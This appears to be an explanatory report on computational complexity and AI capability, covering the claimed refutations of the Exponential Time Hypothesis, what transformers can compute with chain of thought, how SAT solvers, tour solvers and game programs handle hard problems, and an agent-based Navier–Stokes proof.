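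Each level of this recursion squares K, the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, and multiplies the exponent for each bit on a link by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√(log K), which is where the √(log n) in the theorem comes from. It also means that reducing the exponent substantially takes a very large network. Starting from 4 nodes, ten levels divide the exponent by 32 but increase the network to 2²⁰⁴⁸ nodes.

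OpenAI's paper contains a similar method in an appendix and a different, slightly slower one in its main text. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the slower method with the formula "(A or B) and (B or C)", which has five solutions. The clauses share B, so we can't count their solutions separately. We therefore introduce a parameter, T, and replace B in the second clause with (1 − T)·B + T·C. When T is 0, this is the original formula. When T is 1, the second clause is just C, so the formula splits into "A or B", with three solutions, and "C", with one, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3.

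For values of T in between, the same calculation gives a straight line, 5 − 2T. If we know the line's height at T = 1 (3) and its slope (−2), we can work back to the answer at T = 0 without counting the tangled formula. For larger formulas the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm needs its height and several rates of change at many values of T. Most of the difficulty is in limiting the computation needed to find those rates of change.

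### How large a formula would have to be

The exponent in the theorem shrinks extremely slowly as a fraction of n. If the constants multiplied out to 1, the algorithm would be no faster than exhaustive search at n = 65,536, where log n is 16 and both log log n and √(log n) are 4. At n = 2²⁵⁶, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, its running time would be 2^(n/2). It would catch up with PPSZ at about 2⁵⁶⁰, or 10¹⁶⁸, variables.

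The real constants are much larger. Dias and Lima traced them through OpenAI's appendix for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. They found that the proof guarantees no improvement over exhaustive search until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

Majdoddin calculated the crossover points between Anthropic's algorithm and the best older ones, then reduced them by tightening the analysis and changing parts of the algorithm.

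| Algorithm | Formulas | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | one clause per variable | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | one clause per variable | 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 trillion) variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 billion) variables |
| OpenAI's, from its appendix | one clause per variable | 2^(44 billion) clauses |

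Writing down the number 2^(8.6 billion) in binary would take about a gigabyte. Even 2⁴²⁰ is about 10¹²⁶, and a formula with only one clause per variable is unusually sparse.

Majdoddin's paper is a preprint written with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, and some of its figures for general 3-SAT are estimated rather than proved. But a separate calculation by a researcher named Tulsyan also gave 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses for the published algorithm, and Majdoddin's model reproduces a figure that Szeider had worked out independently. The figures would have to be enormously wrong for the algorithm to be useful.

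Better engineering probably won't close the gap either. Majdoddin studied what he calls grid algorithms, which at each level arrange the nodes in a rectangle and merge its rows and columns. Anthropic's algorithm is one of them. He proved that the exponent per bit of such an algorithm cannot fall below 1/log K, however its other parts are designed. Beating the older methods on general 3-SAT requires an exponent on the order of one ten-thousandth. He therefore estimates that no grid algorithm can beat them on formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

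OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but Majdoddin thinks its crossover point would stay near 2^370,000 even with improvements he could justify but not prove. He also argues that a usable algorithm would need a kind of rewriting that his theorem doesn't cover, though that rewriting would not be enough by itself.

The reviewers differ slightly in tone on the consequences. Williams told The Standard that the result is still theoretical but "opens up the possibility" of much more efficient computing in many areas. Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside his field to see immediate consequences. For now the crossover estimates support Impagliazzo's expectation, though Williams was talking about what later algorithms might do.

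### What the Satisfiability Hypothesis preserves

The theorems that assumed ETH are also weakened less than the headlines suggested. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, publishing as the MIT Hardness Group, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It is the conjecture that, for every constant ε above 0, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The paper proves this equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables, n, in place of L. The new algorithms don't contradict the hypothesis, because the exponent in their running time grows as n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other fixed power of n below 1.

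To prove that another problem is hard, theorists show how to translate a 3-SAT formula of size s into a case of that problem. A larger translation gives a weaker conclusion. One such problem is finding a round trip that visits every junction once on a map whose roads never cross. The translation produces a map with about s² junctions, so ETH implied that no algorithm could solve the problem for n junctions in much less than 2^√n steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that no algorithm can solve it in 2^(n^0.49) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below one half in the exponent. For a million junctions, √n is 1,000 and n^0.49 is about 871, so the exponent falls by roughly 13%, although neither hypothesis gives an exact figure for a particular map.

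Brunner and colleagues list about twenty results of this sort that still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For some problems on arbitrary networks of n nodes, such as colouring the nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes match, ETH implied an exponent proportional to n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n raised to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99.

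Some of the lost factors do matter at realistic sizes. One example is choosing one person from each of k rows of k people so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, and under ETH no algorithm could do much better. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the Satisfiability Hypothesis doesn't rule out a running time like 2^k. With 20 rows, that would be about a million steps instead of 10²⁶. A theorem that used to exclude such an algorithm no longer does, though nobody has one, and straightforward translations into SAT don't produce one from the new results.

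The methods behind the refutation also seem unlikely to disprove the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in one family, those with two balanced stages of merging, can run in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any c above 0, though other algorithms still might.

A faster counting algorithm can even establish new limits that rest on no conjecture. Extending a result in OpenAI's paper, Wu and Wang prove that a particular function of m input bits needs at least on the order of m·√(log m) gates for infinitely many values of m. If a smaller circuit were enough, a machine could guess it and use the fast counter to confirm that it makes no mistakes, which would take less time than an existing theorem allows. Proved limits on general computers are usually modest, and this one is too. For a million bits, √(log m) is about 4.5, so the limit is a tiny number of gates per bit compared with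 the exponential requirements that theorists conjecture.

### Relying on the remaining conjectures

People trusted ETH for 27 years largely because nobody could refute it. The failed attempts were good evidence about what human researchers could find with the methods they had, but weaker evidence about what a better mathematician could find. Conjectures of this kind are therefore an awkward basis for claims about a superintelligence. Two companies' systems apparently reached the same result on the same day, which suggests that the best AI systems of that autumn were capable of finding it, and that neither company was just lucky.

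P ≠ NP is a safer assumption than ETH was. It assumes less, and a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would also solve thousands of other problems that people have attacked by different routes without success. Some leading researchers, including Williams, doubted the stronger hypotheses long before an AI system attacked them. The loss of ETH is not a sign that the other conjectures will fail.

Whether these hypotheses are true matters less than it seems for what an AI system could do in practice, though. Refuting ETH has made no usable 3-SAT formula easier to solve, and ETH never ruled out an algorithm that takes 1.01ⁿ steps. On a machine performing a billion steps a second, that algorithm would solve any formula with 2,000 variables in under half a second, where PPSZ would need about 10²³² runs. Discovering such an algorithm would be far more useful to an attacker than the refutation announced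 in October.

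## What transformers can compute, and in how many steps

Most of today's leading AI systems are built on the transformer, a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Some researchers claim that transformers can solve far fewer problems than computers in general. If they are right, the theorems about P and NP hardly matter for such a system, because it would already fail on much easier problems. Whether they are right depends heavily on whether the system has to reply at once or can first write notes and run programs.

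### A single forward pass

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through a fixed number of layers, often a few dozen. In each layer, a step called attention mixes each list with a weighted average of the others, giving more weight to the tokens that look relevant. The layer then does a small fixed calculation on each list separately. After the last layer, the model chooses the next token. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

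A longer text adds lists but not layers. The network processes all the lists at the same time, so a forward pass does a great many calculations in parallel and only a few in sequence.

Theorists compare a transformer's forward pass with circuits of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a polynomial number of gates. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether most of its inputs are 1). Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why a forward pass belongs in this class. Each part of a transformer layer can be turned into a small circuit, and because the number of transformer layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth. Attention needs the majority gates because it has to average n numbers.

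The result assumes that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens, or roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. If the precision stays constant as the text gets longer, a forward pass falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and provably cannot determine whether most of a string's bits are 1.

Circuits in TC⁰ can multiply and sort, but they seem unable to follow a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, shuffles them hundreds of times and asks where the ball is. A person can follow the ball through each shuffle, but a transformer's forward pass has the same few dozen layers however many shuffles there are. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers that had to answer a task of this kind at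 once were usually right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five answers.

But nobody has proved that the cup problem is outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC⁰ equals P is unknown, so most statements about what a forward pass cannot do rest on a conjecture, as NP-hardness results do. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) did prove that one layer cannot find a person's grandparent in a large enough genealogy, but real models have many layers.

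### What intermediate steps add

A model can also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes leads to another forward pass, which can use everything written so far. The text works as memory, and the number of sequential steps is no longer fixed.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power chain of thought adds to a transformer for an input of n tokens.

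| Tokens written before the answer | Example for n = 1,000 | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | 10 | only problems that need very little memory, on the order of log n bits |
| about n | 1,000 | everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, including the cup problem |
| any polynomial number, such as n² | 1 million | everything in P and nothing else |

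Ten extra tokens therefore add very little. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a tighter result, under which about log n tokens leave the model inside TC⁰. A thousand tokens, however, are enough to record the ball's position after each of a thousand shuffles.

To prove the results in the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine and writes one token for each step the machine takes. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. Conversely, roughly n² + t² steps are enough for an ordinary machine to imitate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t. So a transformer that writes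 polynomially many tokens can solve the same problems as an ordinary computer running in polynomial time, and it cannot solve NP-hard problems unless P equals NP.

The weights in this proof are constructed, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the theorem doesn't show a model can learn them. Their network also differs a little from the usual design; for example, its attention gives equal weight to the best matches and none to the rest. They also acknowledge that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

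A transformer can take these steps without writing them out as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that looped transformers, which run the same layers for repeated rounds before writing anything, can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in as many rounds as the chain has steps. The rounds still have to happen one after another.

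### What universality costs

A transformer can be universal, meaning able to run any program, if there is no limit on how much it writes. Pérez and colleagues proved this in 2021, using constructed weights and a non-standard form of attention. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing language model, with its trained weights unchanged, becomes universal when a simple program gives it an external memory to read and write. In 2024 he and his colleagues removed the need for external memory by showing that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a suitable prompt, correctly applied each of the 2,027 rules of a universal system. It could therefore in principle run any program by generating text for long enough.

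These proofs establish what is possible, but the computation can take far more time and memory than it would on an ordinary processor. An ordinary processor runs a billion steps in about a second. A model that writes one token per step, at 100 tokens a second, needs ten million seconds, or about 116 days. It may also exceed its context window (the text a model can use at one time). If everything it has written must stay in view, the window must hold a billion tokens, even if the computation never uses more than a megabyte of memory.

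Several newer constructions try to reduce this overhead. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) compares their growth rates. The table applies those rates to a computation that takes a billion steps and uses one megabyte (eight million bits) of memory, ignoring constant factors.

| Construction | Numerical precision | Context window | Tokens written | Time at 100 tokens a second |
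|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | grows slowly with the number of steps | 1 billion | 1 billion | 116 days |
| Circuit simulation | fixed | 30 billion | 30 billion | 9.5 years |
| PENCIL | grows slowly with the number of steps | 8 million | 1 billion | 116 days |
| One queue | fixed | 8 million | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 million years |
| Many queues, Li and Wang | fixed | 8 million | 2 billion | 8 months |

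The circuit simulation comes from the 2024 paper with the five-way guessing result. The simulation rewrites the computation as a circuit, which makes it about 30 times longer in this case, and the model then computes the gates one at a time.

PENCIL, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the model erase intermediate steps once it has the result it needed from them. The context window then only has to be about as large as the memory the original computation used. This is the best combination in the table. Yang and colleagues also trained small models to erase steps this way while solving logic puzzles.

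The one-queue method is from an earlier paper by Li and Wang, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025). The method keeps the network's size and precision fixed. The model treats its context as a queue, reading the oldest symbol and adding a new one at the end. Changing one symbol in the middle can therefore require copying the whole memory, which is why the method needs so many tokens.

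Li and Wang's improved version uses many queues of increasing length, and most changes affect only the short ones. They calculate that about 6,000 attention units, a realistic number for a large model, would reduce the slowdown to a factor of about two for any memory that could physically exist. But their construction needs a separate token for every combination of symbols at the front of the 6,000 queues. With three possible symbols in each queue, the vocabulary has more than 10²⁸⁰⁰ tokens, while real models have perhaps a few hundred thousand. As with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a method with a good growth rate can still be impossible to use because its constant is too large.

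*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives another construction, with weights that take only three values. It still needs only about one token per step, but the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The weights in all five rows of the table are constructed rather than learned, and Li and Wang leave open whether ordinary training would ever find theirs. So there is good evidence that transformers can in theory imitate other machines efficiently, but not much evidence that large trained models work anything like this.

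### Letting a processor do the steps

The figure of 116 days is optimistic because it counts Turing machine steps. A single processor step can take many Turing machine steps, since a processor can reach any place in its memory directly, while a tape head has to travel there. The model would also need an error rate below about seven per ten billion tokens to have an even chance of writing a billion tokens without a mistake.

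Using more copies of the model doesn't shorten the wait when each step depends on the result of the last. In September 2026, as Sunehag recounts, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents had written about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours while producing a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Each agent averaged only about 41 tokens a second. At that speed, a single chain of a billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, would take more than nine months.

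A model that can write and run a program avoids nearly all of this time. A program of 500 tokens takes five seconds to write, and the processor then carries out the billion steps in about one second. Often the model can write even less by calling existing code. Sunehag gives the example of the numerical library NumPy, which solves a system of linear equations with a single command.

Whether the model "itself" did the computation depends on what Sunehag calls the system boundary. The processor's work is outside help if the boundary includes only the trained network, but it belongs to the system if the boundary also includes the files and tools. The wider boundary is the right one for judging danger, provided that the system has access to those tools, because an attack does the same damage whichever component did the arithmetic.

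Giving a transformer tools doesn't remove the general limits on computation. If the best available method for a problem needs 10³⁰ steps, running it on a processor won't help. Someone also has to find the right program, and for a task like negotiating a contract there may not be one.

### Claims of a hard ceiling

Sikka and Sikka (2025) make the boldest recent claim, in *Hallucination Stations*. Attention over a prompt of N tokens takes about N² × d operations, where d is the length of each token's list of numbers. They argue that a model can get a task that needs more operations than this right only by accident. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task needing n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". As proof, they cite the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, under which machines with more time can solve more problems.

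For a single pass, the basic idea is sound, since no machine can complete a computation that needs more steps than it takes. But the hierarchy theorem only guarantees that some problems need the extra time, and it doesn't show that a particular task is among them. Two of Sikka and Sikka's own examples fail for this reason:

- Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps by the simple method. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, which is 2n² numbers, so N² is at least 4n⁴. Their formula therefore allows more operations than the task needs.
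- They say that a model cannot work out how many strings of length k are possible with n tokens, because listing them all takes nᵏ steps. The number of strings is simply nᵏ, which takes a few multiplications to calculate.

The paper's example of checking a route through 20 cities is also weaker than it looks. According to the paper, confirming that the route is the shortest requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. But an exact method from the 1960s, which builds up the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities, needs around 400 million steps. A model that wrote this program could have the answer within seconds.

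The larger problem is that the limit applies to one pass, and a model makes another pass for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka only briefly discuss reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. They "intuitively" doubt that these models overcome the limit, because each pass is still subject to it and the number of tokens allowed is too small. The first reason conflicts with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which shows that many limited passes can together perform any polynomial-time computation. The second is a fair practical point about doing a billion-step calculation token by token, but it doesn't apply when the model can run the calculation on a processor. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more.

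Errors that build up over a long chain of steps set a different kind of limit. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on a simple form of planning: puzzles that require a sequence of moves from a starting arrangement to a target. The model has to keep track of the arrangement exactly, and one wrong move spoils the answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50.

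Guo and colleagues explain this with a simple model of errors. In their fit for GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake starts at about 2% per step and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each step taken. The chance of reaching step m without a mistake is then at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.001 × m(m + 1)/2),

which falls to 50% at 22 steps. They call this point the deterministic horizon, and across their models it was between 19 and 31 steps.

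Those models do have this horizon, but it isn't mathematically fixed, because the bound depends on their error rates. Guo and colleagues estimated those rates from the same accuracy figures that the bound describes. A model with a tenth of GPT-4o's error rates would reach about 99 steps before its chance of success fell to 50%. Lack of memory doesn't cause the horizon. Guo and colleagues estimate that attention in GPT-4o could distinguish about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵ states, which is 18,425 bits of information, while an arrangement of 16 items needs only about 44 bits.

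Guo (2026) makes stronger claims in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis with the same main title. Guo says that the number of layers and the length of the lists set a ceiling on the horizon that no amount of training can move. But the theorem behind this gives only an upper bound on how the horizon grows, and the bound's constant depends on the starting error rate. By the thesis's formula, halving that rate more than doubles the horizon, so training that makes each step more reliable would extend it. The units don't match either. The theorem measures depth as steps multiplied by layers, so a horizon of 27 in a model with 32 layers would be less than one step. The experiments used models from GPT-2 to Llama-2 13B, all very small by 2026 standards.

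The thesis also calls some tasks "provably impossible" in a single pass, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Their impossibility depends on the unproved belief that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes containing those problems.

Both works recommend handing exact calculations to a tool. In the puzzle experiments, models with tools were right 76–94% of the time, compared with 17–42% for models relying on a chain of thought. Checking intermediate steps also helps. In the thesis's example, a legal question takes 12 steps with a 3% chance of error at each, so the chance of at least one error is 31%. Redundant checks reduce this to 3.2% in theory and 4.7% in practice.

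Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which a single wrong step ruins the result. They make no such prediction for writing, conversation or approximate reasoning, where many different answers will do. Persuading someone to reveal a password is closer to these tasks. Breaking into a computer often requires exact steps, but a system attempting it can usually run and test them on a computer of its own.

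## How solvers, game programs and language models do on hard problems

Computer programs routinely solve logical formulas with millions of variables, find nearly optimal routes through a million cities and beat every human at chess, although the general versions of these problems are intractable. The same programs fail on other problems of the same kinds with a few hundred variables. The record of real programs is therefore a better guide than the growth rate of worst-case running time when judging which hard problems a capable machine could probably solve.

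### How solvers learn from contradictions

Most programs that solve large industrial SAT formulas use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The program guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and repeats until it finds a solution or a contradiction.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not-A or not-C or D" and "not-A or not-C or not-D". The program sets A to true, guesses values for 30 unrelated variables, and then sets C to true. The first clause now requires D to be true, and the second requires it to be false. A simple program would go back and change its latest guesses, and it could run into the same contradiction under all 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of the 30 unrelated variables. A clause-learning program traces the contradiction to A and C both being true and adds the clause "not-A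 or not-C" to the formula, so it never tries that combination again.

Clause learning works well on formulas that describe something people designed, such as a circuit or a delivery plan. These designs consist of many small parts that affect each other in limited ways, so most contradictions have only a few causes and the learned clauses are short. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman measured this kind of structure by looking for a "backdoor", a small set of variables that, once set correctly, leaves a problem that is easy to solve. In a logistics formula with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of 12. A program given these 12 variables would have to try at most 4,096 combinations of values instead of 2⁶⁷⁸³. Real solvers have to find the backdoor themselves, but they focus their guesses on variables from recent contradictions, which often leads them to the important ones.

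### Small formulas that stay hard

To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three variables at random for each clause and puts "not" in front of each with a 50% chance. Nearly all such formulas have a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none do when there are many. In large formulas, the change happens abruptly at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

David Mitchell, Selman and Hector Levesque showed in 1992 that the hardest random formulas are close to this threshold. Far below it, almost any sensible guesses lead to a solution. Far above it, a program runs into a contradiction after a few guesses and can rule out large numbers of combinations at once. Near the threshold, it has to guess many values before it reaches a contradiction. In 2001 Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen reported, as an advance, that their program could handle formulas of this kind with 700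 variables and no solution.

In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved a theorem that explains much of the difficulty. Every clause that a solver learns follows from earlier clauses by a rule called resolution, which combines "X or D" and "Y or not-D" into "X or Y". When the solver reports that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses amount to a proof by resolution. Chvátal and Szemerédi showed that for nearly all random formulas with enough clauses per variable to have no solution, even the shortest such proof is exponentially long. Their theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it limits only programs that reason by resolution. The formula about 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 holes is also hard for these programs, because people solve it by counting and resolution has no short way to count.

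Finding a solution can be much easier than proving that none exists. In 2002 the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina described survey propagation, a method that passes estimates back and forth between clauses and variables. It can solve random formulas with a million variables at about 4.2 clauses per variable, just below the threshold.

Ciphers are a more practical example of small, hard formulas. Researchers can write the task of recovering a secret key as a SAT formula with far fewer variables than many industrial formulas have. Solvers can break weakened versions of modern ciphers this way, but not the full versions. An attacker with an excellent SAT solver can therefore find bugs in a large program but still be unable to read a properly encrypted message.

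Some problems fall between these extremes, and a solver can settle them with a great deal of work. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to answer the old question of whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, yet 800 processor cores ruled them all out in about two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

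### Measuring a tour against an unknown optimum

The travelling salesman's world tour of 1,904,711 cities, mentioned earlier, is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour, though nobody knows what the shortest tour is.

A tour uses exactly two roads at each city, one to arrive and one to leave. Suppose we relax the problem by letting a program use fractions of roads, such as half of one and half of another, as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, even for many cities. Every real tour is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so the relaxed answer can't be longer than the shortest real tour and is a lower bound on its length.

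At first the bound is loose, because the relaxed answer may consist of several separate loops. The program then adds rules that every real tour satisfies. For example, a tour must cross between any group of cities and the rest at least twice. Each new rule excludes some impossible answers and pushes the bound up towards the true optimum. For the world tour, the remaining gap is about 3,600 km out of 7.5 million km.

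To find an exact solution, a program has to close the gap completely. It picks a road, considers the tours that use it separately from those that don't, and drops any group of tours whose lower bound is longer than the best tour found so far. The 85,900-city problem came from the design of a computer chip, and David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues needed about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, to prove that they had the best tour. Checking every tour would have taken far longer, because there are more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ of them.

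### Chess and Go without a solution

Theorists have proved hardness results for chess and Go that don't depend on P ≠ NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that any program that can always determine whether White can force a win in chess on boards of any size needs exponential time. John Michael Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983.

These theorems are about boards that can grow without limit, while a real chessboard has 64 squares. A program with enough memory could store the right move for every position, but there are more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Programmers have done this only for endings with up to seven pieces. In some of those, a forced win takes more than 500 moves.

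In other positions, programs use estimates to limit their search. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves by brute force means considering about 10²⁴ sequences. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. Narrowing the choice to five moves each time would leave only about ten million sequences. The search would still be exponential, but with a base of 5 instead of 250, and the program would miss any good move that was not among the five.

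Training can replace even more of the search. Sunehag mentions a transformer trained on the scores a chess engine gave to moves after searching. It plays strongly without looking ahead during the game, because its weights retain some of the benefit of the engine's earlier search.

A program can play a game far better than people without having solved it. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it would lose to an ordinary amateur. It won by setting up a kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged, and an amateur who learned the method could win that way too. A system whose heuristics are superhuman on average may therefore still fail badly in ways that a determined opponent can find.

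These results are a good test of Nathan Myhrvold's claim that computational hardness will protect human work. Hardness protects jobs only if people remain better than machines at the hard problems, and in chess and Go they haven't. Professional players still have jobs because audiences like to watch people compete.

The Myhrvold passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI* also lists skills he thought machines would not match in the foreseeable future, such as running over rough terrain and interpreting body language. Nobody has shown that either skill is NP-hard, so if they are difficult for machines, it is for some other reason. His argument from hardness was mainly about mathematics, where AI systems have since made rapid progress.

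### Apple's puzzles and the replies

A chess program runs its search on an ordinary processor, but a language model can also try to carry out a search in its own text. *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), a much-discussed Apple paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested how far models get with this on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, taking pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

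Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write a long chain of thought with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

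Many readers took this as proof that the models don't really reason. The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, in which Alex Lawsen, with an Anthropic model listed as co-author, raised several objections:

- The models had to write out every move. At about ten tokens a move, a 13-disc solution takes around 82,000 tokens, more than the experiment's limit of 64,000.
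- Some of the river puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, six or more pairs can't cross under the rules, so a model that correctly said so would still have scored zero.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

Lawsen later said that the reply had begun partly as a joke and contained mistakes, but its objection about impossible puzzles is correct. The token limit explains only part of the failure. The critic Gary Marcus noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the test, solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs, although an eight-disc solution needs only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens.

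Slips alone don't fully explain this drop either. A model that gets each move right 99.8% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the 127 moves for seven discs about 78% of the time and the 255 moves for eight discs about 60% of the time. Errors must have become more frequent as the solution got longer, or the models must sometimes have given up. Guo and colleagues found rising error rates in the similar tests described earlier.

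The experiment is weak evidence about computational hardness because the Tower of Hanoi is not a hard search problem. A few lines of code solve it, and only the length of the answer grows exponentially. The block puzzle is more relevant because finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general. Finding some plan is still easy, since a player can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks. Shojaee and colleagues mainly measured how long a model could follow a procedure without a mistake.

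The objection about programs also has a limit, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model may be recalling the code. Recall makes little difference to what the model can accomplish, but it makes a correct program weaker evidence of how the model would do on an unfamiliar puzzle.

Tests with SAT formulas are more direct. In 2024 Rishi Hazra and colleagues gave GPT-4 random 3-SAT problems and found that its accuracy fell sharply near the threshold where problems are also hard for conventional solvers. It did much better when it only had to translate the problem into a formula and a solver did the search. In SATBench, a 2025 test by Anjiang Wei and colleagues that turns formulas into short stories, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 65% of the hard problems that had no solution, where guessing would give 50%. These models are old by late 2026, so their scores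 are weak evidence about current systems. But a newer model can also either search in its own text or call a solver, and the solver takes far less computation and is more reliable.

A model can decide what is worth computing and leave the exact work to a solver, but choosing what to give the solver can take skill. Sunehag's example is a program that finds routes and accepts landmarks a route must pass through. A model can propose landmarks, look at the route the program returns and revise the landmarks. It can also use information from a failed attempt to decide what to try next. With practice, it may learn to predict what the program will return and call it less often.

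### The Navier–Stokes run

The most striking recent success on a hard problem came from a large group of language models working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, under these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

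OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. In the proof, a fluid at rest begins to move under a smooth outside force and forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI says that its system proved C and D.

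Different groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model, worked on different versions of the problem. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the Euler problem, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used the company's Codex software to pass the most useful ideas between them. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. By then the agents had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, spent another 17 hours writing and checking a version of the proof in Lean.

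A single agent working without a break would need about a century to do the work that 10,000 agents did in 88 hours. But OpenAI could afford it. The company's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated $6–10 million, based on the price of the company's best public model. The software developer Simon Willison calculated $15 million for all 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote on every problem they tried, but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

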